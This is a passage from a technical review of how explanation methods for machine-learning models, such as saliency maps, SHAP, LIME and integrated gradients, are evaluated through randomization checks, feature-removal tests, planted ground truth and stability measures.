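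This argument explains some similarity partway through the test, but it is weaker at the end. Once every layer is random, no learned lower layers remain to explain the similarity, so a map that still looks the same cannot depend on the learned weights.

Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the input upwards might be more meaningful, because it destroys the strongly activated features first. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared this with the usual order, which starts at the output, on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, randomizing a single layer reduced accuracy to chance. But SSIM fell faster when they started at the input, and the gaps between methods were smaller. Guided backpropagation and a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions seemed almost unaffected in the usual order, but were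 noticeably more sensitive when randomization started at the input. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues also proposed two new versions of the test. The smoothed version reduces noise before it compares the maps. It makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their explanations for the trained model and for the randomized one:

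q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

Here eᵢ and êᵢ are the explanations of copy i before and after randomization, and ρ is a similarity measure, in this case SSIM. The results changed little beyond N = 50.

Smoothing greatly increased the SSIM of the gradient-based methods, making them look worse, and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as the noise argument predicts. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap between methods, or this kind of averaging does not remove enough noise. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the explanation method itself, so smoothing may also remove a real feature of the method being tested.

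The entropy-based version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the explanation becomes after the tester has randomized the whole model:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e), where ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

To compute the entropy ξ, the software sorts a map's scores into bins (Hedström and colleagues used 100), and pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Suppose there are only four bins. If 90% of a trained model's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the randomized model's scores spread evenly over all four, the entropy is 1.39 and q is about 3.3. Random numbers have about the same entropy before and after randomization, so a method that ignores the model and returns noise scores near zero instead of near-perfectly.

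This version also misses some changes. Entropy ignores where the scores are, so if randomization moved every score to a different pixel, the map would change completely but q would still be zero. If randomization made the map perfectly flat, its entropy would be zero and q would be −1, the lowest possible value, even though the explanation had clearly changed.

Hedström and colleagues ran the entropy-based test on ten methods, using ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method ranked first on every task. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the ε-rule version of LRP ranked slightly below random scores, which the researchers had included as a control.

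The researchers also scored the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1. A test scores higher when its results hold steady under minor disturbances to the images or weights and change under severe ones. In all 16 combinations of task and method group, one of the two new versions scored highest, but the improvement was often small. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74.

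### The similarity measure can decide the verdict

The result of a randomization test can depend heavily on how the explanations are compared, as Angelakis (2026) shows in *qZACH-ViT*. qZACH-ViT is a small classifier for medical images that divides each image into 196 patches and produces its own explanation, a map of how much evidence each patch supplies for a class. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps before and after on 28 images. Their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of scores point in the same direction, was 0.963, so the explanation seemed to have barely changed. But the top-scoring 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

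Cosine similarity is high here because all the scores are positive and the map is smooth. For example, the scores (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because both are close to (1, 1, 1), but the order of the three features is reversed, so their rank correlation is −1.

Angelakis ran the same check on other explanation methods for the model. The two rollout methods in the table trace how information passes between patches from layer to layer, and one of them also uses gradients.

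| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, integrated gradients is the most sensitive to the weights and gradient attention rollout is the least. By top-10% overlap, RISE is the most sensitive and integrated gradients is fifth of six. Angelakis describes integrated gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but the rank correlations and overlaps do not support that. Small differences in the table mean little with only 28 images. However, the disagreement between the two measures for RISE is too large to dismiss, since its cosine similarity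 indicates an unchanged map and its overlap is at chance level.

### Rejecting a method and ranking the rest

Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects an explanation, and that it cannot show which of two passing methods is better. The later results support this conclusion, because the ranking of methods depends on the similarity measure and the task.

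A yes-or-no test still needs a standard for how much change is enough. Hedström and colleagues count any change as a pass, and by that standard every method they tested passes, including guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues use a stricter and more useful standard, under which a method is unsuitable if it doesn't respond to something that the task requires it to reflect. Guided backpropagation responds to the early layers of a network but hardly at all to the later ones that determine the class, so it is a poor guide to why the network predicted one class rather than another. Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness without randomization, by comparing maps for two different classes in a trained network, so the objections to random weights don't apply to their result.

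SplitLRP's failure is also fairly convincing. After randomizing the layers that choose the class, the signed rank correlation with the original scores was still at least 0.999. Features that the lower layers ignore should keep their low scores, but that can hardly explain such a high correlation.

Passing may require only a small change to a method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP to use the scores for every label, not just the chosen one, and to set some features to zero. Both methods then pass. The paper suggests that the change may improve the maps, but a pass cannot establish that, and the paper calls for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

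Sarpong and Commey still include randomization in their 2026 checklist for reporting explanations. They ask researchers to report at least one of the two original tests, and they advise against basing strong claims about how a particular model reasons solely on a method that is largely insensitive to randomization. They also ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, whatever the result of the randomization test.

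## Tests against a known or measurable answer

A method can pass a randomization test and still give features the wrong scores. To check the scores, some researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. Others build the data or the model themselves, so that they know which features matter.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed disturbing an image's regions in order from highest-scoring to lowest and measuring how fast the class score falls. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the masking method of that name, developed this idea into two tests that are now standard.

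The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the explanation.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, such as black or an average color, and record the model's score for the class.
3. Repeat until no original pixels remain, plot the class score against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the class score fell early. Suppose an image has four patches and the model's score for "goldfish" starts at 0.9. Removing the patches in one explanation's order lowers the score to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which gives an area of about 0.27. Another explanation's order gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05, and an area of about 0.68, so the first explanation did better.

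The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area under the model's score curve indicates a good explanation. Occlusion tests cover or blur whole regions instead of single pixels. Hiding a few pixels can be enough to change a model's classification. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an image that the model classified differently once about 4% of its pixels, chosen by RISE, were hidden.

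Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, ran both tests on eight methods, using ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 classifier. Five of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.059 | 0.500 |
| LRP | 0.071 | 0.603 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.387 |
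| RISE | 0.134 | 0.642 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.616 |

Of the eight, integrated gradients ranked first on deletion and RISE ranked first on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this is because deletion starts from the original image and favors sharp maps, while insertion starts from an artificial image and favors maps that spread out, since they restore more of the secondary evidence early.

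The main objection to these tests is that the class score may fall only because the model has never seen an image with holes in it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes this as a fundamental limitation that newer versions of the tests have not removed. A method can also be designed to score well on the tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) produces attributions by directly optimizing the insertion and deletion areas, so a high score on those tests is weak independent evidence that its attributions are right.

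### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. This cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held much of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

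Hooker and colleagues' test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. If the explanation found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

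They then tested 18 variants of three methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), training five networks for each setting. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector. The table gives the new networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, where lower is better.

| Pixels removed according to | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
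|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random ranking | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad of the gradient | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad of the gradient | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random ranking, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad did even worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead of their mean.

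Negative scores explain a small part of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative score counted as one of the least important. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods, which ranks pixels the same way as taking absolute values, all three did slightly better than random but still far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why those two did so well. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Integrated gradients again did poorly, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods.

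One weakness of ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first pixel at the top, but a network retrained without it can learn to use the second. Accuracy then doesn't fall, and the test counts a correct explanation as a bad one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend removing pixels in several stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone. A good ROAR result is stronger evidence than a bad one because, they argue, if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network.

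*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR consistently favors blurry attributions. It found the same bias in ROAD, a version of the deletion test that fills each hole with a noisy blend of the neighboring pixels so that the hole's shape reveals less about the class. In Hooker and colleagues' example images, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of these two methods' lead may come from this bias.

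### Planted answers

Researchers can construct data in which they know what determines the label, so they don't have to remove anything from a real photograph. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), each image contains a circle, square or triangle on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the label, so any score an explanation method gives it counts as an error. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package, creates similar test data for time series by adding a short pattern to a background signal and recording where the pattern is.

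With tables of numbers, the planted answer can include the size of each score. One dataset in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has 20 features, of which only five affect the label. In that dataset the rule is linear, so the correct share for feature j is

|wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)| / Σₗ |wₗ(xₗ − x̄ₗ)|

where wⱼ is the feature's weight for the class, x̄ⱼ is its average value, and the sum runs over the five informative features.

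In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note that "ground truth" can mean either what determines the label in the data or what the model uses. The two can differ in these datasets because a network may learn a different rule from the planted one. A faithful explanation should then disagree with the planted answer.

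Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, close the gap by setting the network's weights by hand. Each of their small networks has one behavior that an explanation method might get wrong. In one, a feature matters because its value is zero, such as a heart rate of zero in a model that predicts heart trouble. Gradient times input would give that feature a score of zero. In another, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the explanation methods.

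Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained network but measure what it uses. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of separate parts such as beaks and wings. The true importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Because the birds are computer-generated, researchers can draw one without its wing and leave no hole in the picture. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine widely used methods they tested.

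This is only one possible definition of importance. If f = max(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 1), and "without" means setting a feature to zero, then removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both get a true importance of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them one half. A benchmark that uses the removal formula would mark the Shapley value as wrong, although it is reasonable.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial tables with known answers, and report that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, MAPLE, which fits local linear models using decision trees, did better than the methods based on Shapley values. All the methods got worse as the number of features grew, especially LIME, and exact calculations became impractical beyond ten features. These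 findings come from a short conference abstract without figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

A simple example shows why correlation between features is likely to matter. Suppose a model is f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in real data. At (1, 1), with both features averaging zero, a Shapley method that fills in missing features independently gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. If the method fills them in with values that are realistic given the known features, knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Each feature then gets one half, even though the model never uses x₂. We also can't tell from real data which feature a model uses, because f = x₂ would make the same predictions.

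Outlines drawn by people are a weaker reference than a planted answer, because an explanation that doesn't match the outline may still be right, as with the butterfly and the leaf. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared explanations of 11 vision models with outlines of pets and of disease on chest X-rays. Explanations of larger models did not reliably match the outlines better, and those of some accurate models hardly matched them at all.

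### Models with deliberate faults

People often use explanations to check a model for faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced faults on purpose and checked whether attributions revealed them. Most of their experiments used a network that tells birds from dogs.

For the first fault, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the background, and classified backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The researchers then used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with integrated gradients the highest. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which clearly performed best in ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

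Every method scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, and VarGrad reached 0.98. But the lenient reference was weighted by the attribution for the same background without an animal, so this comparison partly measured each method against itself. The strict comparison is also flawed, because its reference highlights the whole background evenly and a network may need only parts of it. The maps did highlight the background, but neither comparison is a good way to rank the methods.

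The other faults were harder to see:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. For a mislabeled picture, the map looked much the same as the map from a network trained with the correct label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 across methods.
- **Lost weights.** As in the earlier randomization tests, guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly responded when the researchers reset the upper layers of VGG-16.
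- **Unfamiliar images.** They gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient map resembled the map from a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.70, although the rank correlation was about zero. Someone looking at the map could easily miss the mismatch.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw the predictions and an attribution map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients, and some people still recommended it. Participants rejected the models with wrong labels or lost weights more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong.

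### Spurious cues that users do not suspect

In the background experiment, the researchers knew to check the background, but a hospital usually doesn't know what shortcut its model may have learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. A normal model's prediction switched less than 10% of the time.

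For tagged images, they compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the SSIM for models that relied on the tag and for normal models given the same tagged images.

| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal model | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
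| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag better when the model was not using it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut unless the user also checks whether removing the tag changes the prediction. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

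They imitated a user who doesn't suspect the tag by comparing the two models' maps for hand X-rays without one. The SSIM was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so the faulty model's maps looked much like the normal model's. It was only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, so their maps did differ. But a user needs a normal model for comparison to notice this difference, and even then a map of an untagged image can't point to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such differences and concludes, more optimistically, that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

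The study also covered two alternatives to attribution. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, such as "hospital tag". Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. Both could help when the researchers already knew the cue and tested for it, although TCAV still worked poorly on the blur.

In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated a dog-breed model that relied on a spurious cue. Those who hadn't been warned about possible cues gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 with no explanation, and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. After a warning, the median fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad. Only a warning combined with TCAV led participants to reject the model.

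### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot tell users

A better algorithm may not fix some of these failures. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large group of methods is not guaranteed to work for some of the most common uses. Their main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

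The problem is visible in a model with a single feature. If the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), regardless of how the model behaves between or near those points.

| Model | Score for x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f = x | 1 | Output rises |
| f = min(2x, 1) | 1 | No change |
| f = min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | Output falls |
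| f = x(x − 1) | 0 | Output rises |

A positive score does not mean that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output ignores the feature. A rejected loan applicant therefore can't rely on a SHAP score to learn whether a higher income would help, and a hospital can't rely on one to learn whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero as a sign that some eligibility criteria did not affect the trials' survival results. The scores alone can't guarantee this conclusion, though the theorem does not show that it was false.

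The theorem considers any rule that turns a score into a yes-or-no answer about how the model behaves near the input. In the worst case, the rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behavior when it is present, and specificity is how often it reports no behavior when it is absent. If the rule's sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is at most 10%. Someone who ignored the model and answered "yes" 90% of the time would do at least as well.

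The proof needs two main assumptions. The feature must be continuous, with some baseline values outside the region the user is asking about; a black image as the baseline usually meets this condition. The model must come from a class flexible enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks are that flexible, but linear models are not, and the scores do reveal their behavior.

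Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods work better on trained networks than on worst-case examples, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

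Explanation methods can answer some questions reliably. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. The gradient correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature will affect the output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it proves a positive result for methods that score whole groups.

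To answer a specific question, users can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, enough random trials will detect sensitivity to a feature with any desired reliability. In an example with ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. For a single pixel under the same conditions, their formula gives 92% sensitivity after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best when the user already suspects a few features.

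## Stability under small and ordinary changes

A stability test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. The tester makes a change that should hardly matter, such as adding faint noise to an image or retraining the model with another random seed, and measures how much the explanation changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation of one input is only valid if it stays roughly the same for nearby inputs. In one of their examples, an image classifier labeled a photograph "bull mastiff" with a probability of 0.7308. They searched for a nearby image with a very different explanation, in this case a gradient map, and found one that looks almost identical to the original and received the same label with a probability of 0.7307.

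### Three measures of stability

Write e(x) for the explanation of input x, and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability with a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The stability estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. No particular value counts as good, so the estimate is useful mainly for comparing methods. By this measure, LIME and SHAP were less stable than the gradient-based methods. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, their searches for the worst-case change were limited to 40 explanations per input, compared with 200 for the other methods. A shorter search is more likely to miss the worst case, so the real gap may be larger.

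Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is

S(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

In a ReLU network the gradient can jump, which makes the Lipschitz ratio unbounded, but max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores are finite.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that both measures assume the model behaves the same way at x and x′. They divide by the change in the model's behavior instead. One version, relative output stability, is

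max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, c)

Here h(x) is the list of class scores, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the division by e(x) is done feature by feature. The measure includes only inputs x′ that have the same predicted class as x. A higher value means less stability. Two other versions divide by the relative change in the input or in the network's internal activations. Using percentages makes methods with different scales comparable, but attribution scores near zero can dominate the result, because a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100%.

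Agarwal and colleagues compared six common methods and a random control on records of credit applicants, criminal defendants and workers. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best, by 12.7% on average, on the versions of the stability measure that use activations or outputs.

The choice of x′ also matters, because random noise can turn a realistic record into one that could never occur. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, generate altered records that resemble the observed data. This keeps the records near the data manifold, the thin region of the input space where realistic data lie.

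### When a correct explanation jumps

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) shows why an unstable explanation isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose x₂ rises by 0.02, moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01).

| Explanation | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (1.00, 1.01) | Change per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 71 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 4 |
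| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.500, 0.510) | 0.8 |
| Fixed scores | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0 |

The gradient changes by √2, or about 1.41, and dividing by the distance between the two points, 0.02, gives a ratio of about 71. If the points were 100 times closer together, the gradient would still change by 1.41, but the ratio would be about 7,100. The Lipschitz ratio can therefore grow without limit while max-sensitivity stays finite.

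The Shapley value of x₁ at the starting point is 0.505, the average of its contributions when it is added first (1.00) and second (0.01). After the move, these contributions are 1.00 and 0, so the value is 0.500. The Shapley values hardly change because they measure each feature's contribution relative to zero, and both features are still close to 1.

The gradient flips because the model's behavior does. At the first point, a tiny change to x₁ affects the output and a tiny change to x₂ doesn't. At the second point, the reverse is true. An explanation of the effect of tiny changes has to change abruptly between these points, and a smoother one would be less accurate.

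SmoothGrad softens the jump by averaging gradients from both sides of it. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad, and of one variant of LIME, has an upper limit. The limit falls as the noise increases and rises with the steepness of the model. However, averaging can misstate a feature's effect at the point being explained. At the first point in the table, SmoothGrad gives x₂ a score of 0.47, although raising x₂ by 0.001 would have no effect.

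### Shifted inputs and the choice of baseline

Changes that have no effect on what the model does should not change the explanation. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel of every MNIST image, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. They then adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The old and new networks have the same weights and give the same outputs for every digit.

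A model with one pixel is enough to show the problem. Suppose f = 2x, where 0 is black and 1 is white. After the shift, white is 0 and the equivalent model is f = 2x + 2. Both give a white pixel an output of 2, but their explanations differ:

| Method | Score before the shift | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2 | 0 |
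| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in their MNIST network. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps before and after the shift, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was averaging.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed when the researchers added a constant brightness, because the baseline shifted with the data, but it failed when they added a checkerboard pattern. They also chose a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the maps for a digit. The shift was small enough to leave the digit visible, and the cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline.

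These failures come from the baseline. In the shifted images, zero means white, so a baseline of zero compares the digit with a white image instead of a black one. If the tester applied the same shift to the baseline, integrated gradients would give the same scores as before, even with the checkerboard. The test is therefore good evidence that the meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data are coded, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients itself.

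LIME also depends on a reference, the value that replaces the parts of the input it removes. *GLIME* (2023) compared LIME's top features under different references using the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index stayed below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 samples. Two lists of ten features with an index below 0.7 differ in at least two features. More sampling cannot remove this kind of disagreement, because each reference defines a different explanation.

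### Random sampling

LIME can explain the same prediction differently each time it runs, because every run draws new, randomly altered copies of the input. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on breast cancer data. Repeated runs on one patient's record selected different features, and even the top three changed order. Instability is still the most common criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025).

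Part of LIME's poor Lipschitz estimate probably comes from this randomness rather than from the change in the input. If two runs on an identical input differ by 0.1, then two runs on inputs 0.01 apart can give a ratio of 10 even if the model behaves identically at both. Running the method several times on the unchanged input would show how much of the ratio is noise.

Sampling affects SHAP too, because a simple estimator averages over a random sample of feature orders instead of all of them. In the earlier example of f = x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), the feature added second gets the whole output of 6, so a single order gives scores of (0, 6) or (6, 0) instead of (3, 3). With 100 random orders, the typical error in each score is 0.3, and halving that error takes 400 orders. Kernel SHAP, a widely used version, samples sets of features and fits a linear model to the outputs, so its scores also vary from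 run to run when it can't evaluate every set.

More samples reduce the error but take longer, since each one requires another run of the model. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that the most effective way to speed up LIME is to query the model less, which makes repeated explanations less consistent. Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same scores every time, which hides the error without reducing it.

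### Retraining with another seed

Training also involves randomness, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data. Two models trained on the same data can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. *EvoXplain* (2025) found substantially different attribution profiles among models whose predictions were indistinguishable.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are correlated. Their theorem is about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores across a dataset. It considers three properties:

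- **Faithful:** the ranking matches the importance scores of the model it describes.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Suppose a lender's model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next a model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful and complete ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, so it can't be stable. For two interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order half the time. The researchers checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

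Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over many retrained models and report a tie when features are interchangeable. With at least 25 models, the order flips less than 1% of the time. The number of models they recommend for a given pair of features is

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap in importance between the features and σ is how much that gap varies from one training run to the next. If σ is three times Δ, 25 models are enough. If it is ten times Δ, the lender needs 271. When the gap is zero, no number of models can settle the order.

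Averaging helps a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it is less useful for explaining a single model. If the lender uses only one of the 25 models, the average may misdescribe the model that rejected an applicant. The scores vary because the models differ, and Caraker and colleagues make clear that SHAP computes them correctly for each model.

Coarser explanations may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks the regions by their scores and compares these rankings across models. The main correlations were highly stable across training seeds in two kinds of network, although individual attribution maps can vary with the seed.

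### Rotation, lighting and compression

Most stability tests add noise, but images in ordinary use also change in other ways. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them 20 pixels sideways, brightened them, added noise or compressed them heavily as JPEGs. They compared explanations only when the predicted class stayed the same, since a new prediction should get a new explanation.

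The table gives their results for ImageNet photographs, averaged over the five changes and four networks. GradientSHAP is a sampling-based variant of integrated gradients. The last column gives the Jaccard index of the 100 highest scores.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
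| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

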